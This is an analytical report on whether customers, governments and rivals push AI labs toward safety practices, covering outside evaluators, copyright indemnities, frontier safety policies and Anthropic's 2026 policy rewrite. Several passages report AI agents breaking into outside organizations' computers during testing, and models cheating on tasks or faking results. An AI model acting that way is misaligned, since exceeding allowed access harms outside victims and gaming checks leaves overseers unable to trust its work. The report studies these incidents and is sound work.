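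Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, though its published criticism suggests that these ties have not silenced it. But Gyges is right that access at the lab's discretion gives an evaluator much less power than a bank regulator has, and Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators does not by itself change that.

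Buyers also risk punishing the lab that reveals the most. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses several alarming disclosures in the August report, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A buyer who counted such admissions might prefer a lab that had published none. A fairer comparison would put every lab through the same review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took a step in that direction with a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

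### Models that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during testing. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported three incidents on July 30. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built the tests and that a configuration error connected Claude to the internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation.

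Anthropic found those three cases by searching about 141,000 records of its tests. That search missed a fourth, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The fourth case is a good argument for outside review, since Anthropic found it while preparing for one.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the configuration error, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. This willingness resembles the storage example in Gray Swan's test, which makes it more plausible that low-stakes cheating is a useful warning.

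Customers showed little sign of reacting. Both labs gained slightly in Ramp's index between July and October, though the index can't detect customers who spent less without leaving. Because both labs had incidents, a buyer had no obvious reason to switch from one to the other. The known victims were also outsiders rather than the labs' customers.

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action. OpenAI said on August 18 that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). It announced this change after a safety failure, with no visible loss of business customers to prompt it.

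### Can a sincere safety mission mislead?

Even a lab that truly cares about safety may not act safely where buyers can't check. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government.

Anthropic called Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly, then released a related model, Fable 5, two months later. When the government restricted access to Fable 5, Anthropic objected. Cynics see the warnings as marketing. Thompson, writing in June shortly after the release, has some sympathy for them, but he finds it believable that the models were dangerous and that the cautious rollout was justified. He thinks Anthropic's actions also make commercial sense, because labs whose models become interchangeable may never recover their costs. In his view,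 Anthropic stands out for how it justifies those actions.

This is a more serious problem for buyers than hypocrisy would be. A company that believes the world is safer when it leads can count almost any step that keeps it ahead as a contribution to safety. Even if its leaders are sincere, customers can infer little from that about a particular decision.

The best reply is that Anthropic has repeatedly made sacrifices for safety. Dario Amodei made this argument in October in reply to Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin had pointed to deals for $500 billion in computing power, Anthropic's heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law, and a letter to Congress that blamed the hacking incidents on misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals.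 Anthropic later walked back the letter.

Amodei accepted that Anthropic had made mistakes, but he listed decisions that he said had hurt it commercially, such as backing California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, using strict biological safeguards, delaying Mythos and clashing with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs of these decisions were substantial, although he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

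This is strong evidence against the cynics, since a company that used safety only for marketing would have chosen gestures that required less sacrifice. It is a weaker answer to Thompson, because a company can make real sacrifices and still be too quick to believe that its own growth is good for everyone. Amodei also wrote that the race to the top works far better when the company practicing it is at the frontier, which makes Anthropic's commercial success part of its safety strategy.

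Buyers can check individual practices without settling the question of motive. Amodei's claim about biological safeguards is among the easiest to test, because Gray Swan already runs the same biological test on 54 models. Without inside access, nobody can run a similar check on a decision about whether a model is safe to release.

### Who uses the ratings

It is unclear whether any large buyer, insurer or government purchasing body uses these ratings to choose a lab. The criteria Forrester described for comparing model providers did not include a grade for preventing catastrophes, and the Pentagon used its purchasing rules to remove Anthropic's limits rather than reward them. eWeek told its business readers that FLI's results raised questions about how AI vendors govern themselves, but warned that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Gray Swan's tracker is too new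 to have influenced many purchases.

Insurers are a natural audience for these tests, since American auto insurers fund the crash tests that led carmakers to redesign their cars. An insurer that covers damage caused by AI agents could use Gray Swan's cheating rates more easily than FLI's grades, because deleted files and faked results can lead directly to claims. It would first need evidence that models with lower cheating rates cause smaller losses. Even then, it would have little reason to reward precautions against harms that its policies don't cover.

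Large customers could start sooner by writing the tests into their contracts. A bank could require a vendor to publish results for each new model and to let outside reviewers examine its safety claims without giving the vendor a veto. Publishing results for each model would address the wide differences between models from the same lab. Outside review would cover some of what METR saw at Anthropic and customers could not, although a single bank might lack the bargaining power to get such a review.

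## Which safety practices rivals copied, and what made them copy

AI companies have copied both legal protections for customers and safety policies from one another. Within 15 weeks in late 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to cover business customers' costs in copyright lawsuits. Microsoft and Google said they were responding to customers. Rivals also copied Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but most took much longer, and many published their versions only when a deadline agreed with governments arrived.

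### Promises about customers' data

Until March 1, 2023, OpenAI could train its models on any data developers sent through its API. That day it began requiring customers to opt in first, a change that TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* attributes to complaints from developers and users. OpenAI also limited storage to 30 days and offered stricter terms "depending on user needs", an early step toward zero data retention. It launched the ChatGPT API the same day, so it was about to ask many more companies for their data.

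That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the change to customer demand. "Customers clearly want us not to train on their data," he told CNBC, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI No Longer Relies On API Customer Data To Train ChatGPT*. The change may have been smaller than it sounded, though. Slashdot's *OpenAI Will No Longer Use Customer Data To Train Its Models* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described some of the new terms as not necessarily new.

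There is little sign that competition between labs drove this change. OpenAI changed its default after customers complained, but nothing suggests that those customers had left for a lab with better terms. Anthropic has the same default today, but we can't tell from that whether either lab influenced the other.

Security certification raises the same difficulty. Corporate buyers were asking software suppliers for outside security audits long before they bought AI models. Labs that wanted corporate customers would probably have paid for such audits even if their rivals had not.

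The protection also covers only the customers who asked for it. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, but people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to turn training off themselves.

### Copyright indemnities

AI companies train their models on large amounts of copyrighted work, so a business that publishes a model's output risks a lawsuit from someone who recognizes their material in it. An indemnity is a vendor's promise to defend the customer against such a lawsuit and pay the damages. At first, most generative AI vendors disclaimed all responsibility for their tools' output, according to the law firm Proskauer.

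Two image companies offered indemnity before any of the large AI vendors did. Shutterstock says it first indemnified an AI-generated image in May 2023, for a technology company's developer conference. On June 8, Adobe offered indemnity to large businesses that used Firefly, its image generator. *Adobe pushes Firefly AI into big business, with financial cover* (Nellis, 2023) connects Adobe's offer to a rise in lawsuits over the images used to train such tools.

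The four large vendors then made their announcements between September and December.

| Company | Announced in 2023 | What it covered | What it said about customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 7 | Output of its paid Copilot assistants | Some were worried about infringement claims |
| Google | October 12 | Its training data, and output from named products | Many had asked for explicit clarification about training data |
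| OpenAI | November 6 | ChatGPT Enterprise and the developer platform | It was committed to protecting them |
| Anthropic | December 19, in force from January 1 | Authorized use of Claude through the API, and its output | They would have more protection and peace of mind |

Microsoft and Google said they were responding to customers. In *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, Smith and Nowbar (2023) described customers' worry about lawsuits and introduced the promise with the words "To address this customer concern". In *Shared fate*, Suggs and Venables (2023) wrote that many of Google's customers appreciated its general indemnity but wanted to know where they stood on training data. OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) and Anthropic's announcement describe customers as benefiting but don't mention anyone having asked.

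The companies were clearly watching one another. Google's announcement repeats Microsoft's central promise almost word for word, including "we will assume responsibility for the potential legal risks involved". Google went further by explicitly covering its training data. The Information described OpenAI's promise as filling "a glaring gap with some rivals". Nine days after OpenAI's promise, Microsoft extended its own to customers who used OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. A company could buy the same models from either firm, so a difference in legal protection could have decided which one it chose. By the end of the year, Proskauer considered this protection standard for paying customers.

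This fits the founders' argument, except that Anthropic, the safety-branded vendor, came last of the four. It called its indemnity "expanded", so it had presumably offered a narrower one before, but on this practice it was catching up with its rivals. Customers who want protection can apparently lead vendors to copy each other even when no safety-branded vendor goes first.

Companies like to say that they listen to customers, so their promise to pay customers' damages is better evidence than their statements. The law on AI and copyright was unsettled, and a vendor that made this promise accepted a cost it couldn't estimate well. Four companies did so within 15 weeks, probably because they expected to lose sales otherwise. Microsoft also had a model to follow, since it had defended customers against patent claims for about two decades.

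Indemnities meet all the conditions under which the economic models predict imitation. The customer would otherwise bear the harm, its lawyers can read the contract before it signs, many large companies care about the same risk, and the promise doesn't delay a release.

Each promise has limits. Anthropic's did not cover certain claims about customers' prompts, or output that customers had modified or combined with other technology. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's left out users of ordinary ChatGPT. Microsoft pays only if customers kept its content filters on, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2023) found a similar condition in Google's terms.

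Customers who want the legal cover have to leave the filters running, a condition Smith and Nowbar presented as a way to respect authors' rights. The indemnity also shifts part of the cost of accidental infringement from the customer to the vendor, which gives the vendor its own reason to prevent infringing output. Authors, who are outside the sale, gained a little protection because it came with something buyers wanted. Monitoring for misuse also came with something buyers wanted in 2026, when both labs let customers hold the data.

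### How the Responsible Scaling Policy spread

A frontier safety policy is a lab's published set of rules for testing and handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on September 19, 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the concept to METR itself, earlier in 2023.

| Lab | First policy | Months after the RSP | Nearest outside event |
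|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | British AI summit, November 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | Seoul summit, the same month |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | Paris summit, the same month |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17 and 23 | Paris summit, the same month as the draft |

Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That timing fits OpenAI better than Google DeepMind, which took eight months and published its framework only days before governments and AI companies met in Seoul.

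At the Seoul summit on May 21, 2024, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments, including one to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). When they signed, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies signed later. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published policies in February 2025, the month of the French summit, and xAI published a draft.

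If customers had been the main cause, each lab would probably have acted when it was losing contracts or entering a market with cautious buyers, and those times should differ between labs. Meta gives its models away and xAI had few business customers at the time, so buyers probably didn't lead both to act in the same month as Microsoft and Amazon.

The deadline worked only in part. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had not, including all three Chinese signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists only six without one, including the French company Mistral. The two counts differ over IBM, which summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, which published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

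All 12 companies that published a policy had signed the Seoul promises, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did neither. This doesn't prove that signing made the difference, because a company that already planned to write a policy had little reason not to sign. The cluster of publication dates in February 2025 is stronger evidence that it did.

### Laws, researchers and critics

**Laws.** California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which commits it to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. These include measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model hasn't yet reached.

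The EU published its code of practice in July 2025 and California passed SB 53 that September, so neither could have required the labs' first safety policies. Some labs may have seen the rules coming, since the AI Act became law in 2024. The rules better explain why labs later rewrote their policies. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Even Anthropic, which had been revising its RSP for two years, wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect.

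OpenAI published its safety policy before the Seoul summit and before any of these laws, so neither explains why it did so. The British government had asked leading labs to set out their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, which may have helped. OpenAI also recruited from the same small group of safety researchers as Anthropic, and many of them knew METR's proposal. A lab without such a policy could have looked careless to the people it most wanted to hire. This fits Dario Amodei's list of pressures, which puts employees before customers, but the evidence is circumstantial.

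*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that AI companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. The paper doesn't mention sales. The Future of Life Institute says competition may reward profit over safety, and it publishes its *AI Safety Index* (2026) to create pressure for safety.

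xAI shows how little criticism may achieve. Its draft policy had specific capability thresholds and a promise to share test results. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a lab would normally report such tests. Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests were already above the thresholds in the draft, as Stelling and colleagues point out. The final policy, published the next month, no longer contained those thresholds.

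Labs also copied the practice of publishing risk tests alongside a model, usually in a system card or model card. Anthropic didn't start this practice. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, six months before Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The card described tests of whether the model could help make chemical weapons or copy itself to other computers.

Governments also encouraged this practice. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House that included public reporting on their models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave only five of them credit for reporting safety evaluations. Companies that signed early tended to score higher overall, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. The promise may have changed their behavior, or the most willing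 companies may have signed first.

No lab appears to have said that it adopted a frontier safety policy because customers wanted one. By contrast, Microsoft and Google mentioned customers' worries near the top of their indemnity announcements.

### How much of the policy rivals copied

A lab can publish a safety framework that promises little. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a loose one ("we may consider").

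Anthropic scored highest, with only 34 percent. The median was 18 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, with 8 percent. The table combines some of these scores with METR's simpler check of whether each policy contains a given element.

| Lab | Capability thresholds (METR) | Conditions for halting development (METR) | Reducing risk (Stelling and colleagues) | Governance (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall (Stelling and colleagues) |
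|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | Yes | No | 5% | 16% | 16% |

The five policies look much alike on METR's check, and only the scores show how much they differ. xAI counts as having thresholds, but its policy describes thresholds that the company "may utilize". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Such thresholds are close to the publicity label in the earlier example.

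Some companies didn't copy even the basic form of their rivals' safety policies. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, but METR found no capability thresholds in the policies of Naver, Cohere or Nvidia.

Outside review is one of the weakest parts of the policies. METR found something about accountability in all 12. But Stelling and colleagues gave seven of them a score of zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described a senior officer responsible for risk in any detail. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the agreement of the company's leaders.

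The three labs that published policies before the Seoul promises scored 29 percent on average, and the nine that published afterward averaged about 16. One explanation is that labs write more demanding policies when they believe in them than when they have to meet a deadline. But the early labs also had larger safety teams, which could explain the gap, and one of them, Google DeepMind, scored 20 percent, slightly below Meta.

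Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best existing version of every practice would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best practices together would earn 75 percent and the median company earns 20 percent. This fits poorly with the idea that labs compete to match each other's safety, because other industries have long known how to appoint a risk officer or run an internal audit, and neither costs much by a frontier lab's standards.

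The prediction that rivals will copy whatever is cheap is also doubtful, because the main drawback of these practices may be the loss of control. An officer who can stop a release is inexpensive to employ, but the chief executive may have to accept a delay that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

These scores are a limited measure of safety. They rate what a company wrote down, so a careful lab with a short document can score below a careless lab with a long one. AI Lab Watch, a website that looked at a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly above DeepMind. SaferAI also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. The scores describe Anthropic's policy before its February 2026 rewrite. Several labs have since weakened their promises to pause, in some cases by making them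 depend on what competitors do.

### A safeguard that may have spread in practice

The bioweapons classifier, a filter that detects and blocks requests for help with biological weapons, is the best candidate for a catastrophic-risk practice that rivals put into use rather than only wrote into their policies. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its strictest safeguards up to that point, including these filters, and it says some other companies have since built similar ones.

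Bengio and colleagues suggest another explanation. They report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models from different labs reached similar abilities at about the same time, so each lab may have been responding to its own test results. The labs' policies could still have mattered, because a lab that has promised to act at a certain threshold finds it harder to ignore a result that crosses it.

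Few customers would have asked for these filters, which sometimes block legitimate work in biology. But in Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's and Google's biological safeguards stopped most single attempts. So labs sometimes adopt real protections for the public without customers demanding them.

### Comparing the two timelines

Indemnities spread faster than safety policies from the start. Google matched Microsoft's promise in 35 days, whereas OpenAI, the first lab to follow the RSP with its own policy, took about three months. The gap is much wider among the slowest companies. Anthropic, the last of the four large vendors to promise an indemnity, did so 103 days after Microsoft. xAI took 17 months to produce a draft safety policy and nearly two years to produce a final version, which contained less. Mistral, which had signed the Seoul promises, still had no full framework in June 2026, almost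 three years after the RSP.

Part of this gap would exist whatever customers wanted, because a legal team can write an indemnity in weeks, whereas a serious safety policy needs tests that may not exist yet. But that difficulty can't explain why so many companies finished their policies in the month of the Paris summit, or why several of those policies contained so little.

The record on catastrophic-risk practices fits a route through researchers and governments rather than customers. One lab adopts a practice, showing that it is feasible. Outside researchers describe it and compare versions, governments ask other companies to promise the same, and some governments later write it into law. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) helped inform early AI policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* agrees that such frameworks served as a foundation for regulation and counts 11 companies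 that followed Anthropic's lead. This supports the wider claim by Anthropic's founders that a careful lab can change what its rivals do.

Customers may still indirectly help get rivals to copy safety practices. Their money helps keep the careful lab at the frontier, and a legislator can then point to a successful company that already does what a bill would require. This could happen even if customers chose Claude only for how well it programs.

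This evidence comes from very few companies. Those that published policies in February 2025 had accepted the same deadline, so their policies are closer to one observation than to several. There is also no comparable industry without the Seoul summit, so we can't tell whether Meta would otherwise have published a year later or never.

Public statements are a biased record of motives as well. A vendor has an incentive to tell customers that it improved a contract for them, while a lab may prefer to say it adopted a safety policy on principle, even if a large bank had privately asked for one. If purchasing departments have been sending labs questionnaires about dangerous capabilities, both sides might have kept them private. The dates make it unlikely that such requests were the main cause, but they don't rule out some influence from a few important buyers.

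## Safety commitments that loosen when competitors do less

Less careful rivals can also influence a careful lab. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its models became too dangerous, mainly because competitors might not pause too. In September, its chief executive called on the industry to slow down together, and in November the company held back new models without waiting for its competitors.

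### The old pledge and its exceptions

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic pledged not to train or release dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards, so it would have to stop if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved.

According to GovAI, the 2023 version of the pledge let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

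Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post that the company had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily think Anthropic had committed itself regardless of what rivals did. GovAI points out that the exception was in a footnote and that Anthropic failed to correct this impression. A customer who chose Claude because of the pledge was therefore relying on a promise that was weaker than it seemed.

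### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons as a firm commitment, but security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model became a recommendation for the industry.

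| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause | When safeguards can't keep risk acceptable | In two situations that depend on competitors | The same two, though it "would strongly consider" pausing in others |
| If rivals are careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic need not adopt the stronger industry-wide safeguards | Same as version 3.0 |
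| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | A model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models could replace Anthropic's researchers, or AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause |
| Who sees the full risk report | No such report | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |

Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

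An invented example shows what this argument requires. Suppose five labs each add 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, for a total of about 10 percent. If the careful lab stops and the other four don't change, the total falls to about 8 percent. Stopping makes the world less safe only if the other four become riskier by more than half a percentage point each, on average. That could happen if the careful lab's research and example were very valuable to its rivals. But every lab can tell itself that it adds little risk and has a lot of influence, and if all five do so, none of them will stop.

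GovAI gives another argument for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a danger threshold, since the company would then have to add costly safeguards or pause.

### The promises that depend on competitors

Appendix A of the new policy lists three situations in which Anthropic promises to do more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in early December, keeps all three.

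| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it has caught up |
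| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic must therefore delay when it is far ahead or when all its serious competitors are careful. It need not delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous situation and the one most like the present. The race to the top can also stall in that situation, because one careless lab is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the others.

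The promise to adopt a competitor's better safeguard is closer to what Anthropic's founders want from their rivals. GovAI thinks it supports a race to the top and encourages other labs to make the same promise. But the promise covers only safeguards that would cost Anthropic no more than they cost the competitor, and Anthropic does not have to hold back a model while adopting them.

### A threshold disclosed to investors

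The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those crossing its threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for the pace of progress to double. If advances in computing power and algorithms together bring a ninefold improvement in a normal year, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold improvement, or two years' progress in one. In July Anthropic clarified that AI-driven gains wouldn't count if they only offset a slowdown elsewhere.

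*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what Anthropic told investors about this threshold before the company went public. In one amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the next, filed on November 10, it said it had met it, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it already had. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it.

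Anthropic may therefore be close to the point where Appendix A matters, but neither of its promises to delay seems to apply. Amodei wrote in September that AI was starting to speed up its own development across the industry, which makes it hard to claim that no competitor is close. It would be just as hard to show that every competitor has strong safety measures, because no lab scored above a C- in the Future of Life Institute's ratings for controlling dangerous AI.

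The disclosure gives GovAI's argument some support, because Anthropic announced that it had crossed a threshold once crossing it no longer forced the company to stop. But securities law may explain the disclosure just as well, since a company can be sued for leaving important facts out of a prospectus.

### Roadmaps and risk reports

In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report. It says the goals are not "hard commitments" but that it will grade its progress in public. In October, almost three months early, it met one of the harder goals by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters. The system had to do at least as well as the outside hackers Anthropic pays to do the same work (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*).

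The roadmap may also have led to the storage rule that customers resisted. By April 2, two months before the rule took effect, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. If the report led to the rule, a nonbinding goal produced a safeguard that Anthropic expected to be unpopular.

Anthropic must state in its risk reports when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. When Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because other labs would create much of the danger anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report.

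These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse without scrutiny, but a risk report does not stop a release. GovAI notes that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. METR's reviews show that outsiders can find serious weaknesses in the reports, though so far they have reviewed them at Anthropic's invitation.

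### Similar clauses at other labs

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

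Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer. It says some precautions do much less good unless the whole field adopts them, and that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others do. Meta's framework, published the same month, tests whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a Meta model would be less likely to meet that test once a competitor had released an equally dangerous one.

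OpenAI's wording is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because it keeps OpenAI's full requirements in place until a rival releases something dangerous. Anthropic's new policy starts with weaker commitments and adds to them when competitors are careful or far behind, though its old policy worked more like OpenAI's. The wording only partly shows how OpenAI would act, since the company would decide for itself whether a rival's system was dangerous enough to justify loosening its requirements.

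Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, before OpenAI and Google DeepMind published these versions. Rivals that copied its safety policy may have copied the exception too, although each lab had its own reasons to want one. GovAI worries that others will use the 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments further, but the rewrite can't have caused the OpenAI and Google DeepMind clauses, which are older.

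### Was dropping the pledge a mistake?

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They thought Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They preferred dropping it openly to leaving in place a promise that the company would not keep. They had already thought a pause unlikely, so they saw less to lose in giving up the pledge.

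They still think Anthropic gave something up. Breaking the old pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and an actual pause would have warned governments more convincingly than a report admitting that the risk is too high. They also suggest firm promises Anthropic could have made without falling behind, such as a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals. Competition explains why Anthropic avoided an unconditional promise to pause, but it is a much weaker explanation for why Anthropic didn't make these less demanding promises.

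*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises a more basic objection to Anthropic's strategy, which is that the company pushes its competitors to build powerful AI faster while encouraging them to be careful. If even Anthropic's standards are far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, getting everyone to match them isn't worth the extra speed.

### The call to slow down together

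In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. The signers of their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view that it was too risky for any lab to slow down alone.

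In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each gains by not cooperating. Suppose a lab that slows down alone loses 10 percent of its sales because its competitors' models improve faster, and wins back 3 percent from customers who value caution. The lab still loses 7 percent. If all the labs slow down together, none loses sales to the others.

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a way out. He gave two reasons for acting now. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. His plan had three steps:

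1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Rivals agreed within hours. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators (post reproduced in Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right" (Grech, *Dario Is Right*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct (Huxiu, *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面*, 2026).

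Of these three replies, only Altman's contained a specific promise. It shows a rival agreeing to copy a safety practice, but it came too quickly for customers to have caused it. He promised the step that slows a lab least, which fits the prediction that rivals copy inexpensive checks more readily than delays.

President Trump soon rejected the agreement as a gift to China, and Grech complained five days after the essay that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the agreement since. By late November, however, Amodei said a White House accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

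In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He also observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A joint slowdown could help a leader keep its lead, so Anthropic had less to lose from the proposal than a company that was behind. That is a good reason to have someone else set the limits, though not to reject the proposal.

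### What the labs did next

OpenAI had already slowed some of its development after the Hugging Face attack. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported a few days before Amodei's essay. In early September, OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted as a generational leap.

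Huxiu reports that OpenAI also decided not to go public in 2026, and that Altman called going public unwise while safety work was unfinished. Anthropic went ahead with its share sale. People familiar with the matter argued that the stricter disclosure required of a public company was consistent with Anthropic's safety promises. The prospectus amendments about the research threshold lend some support to that argument.

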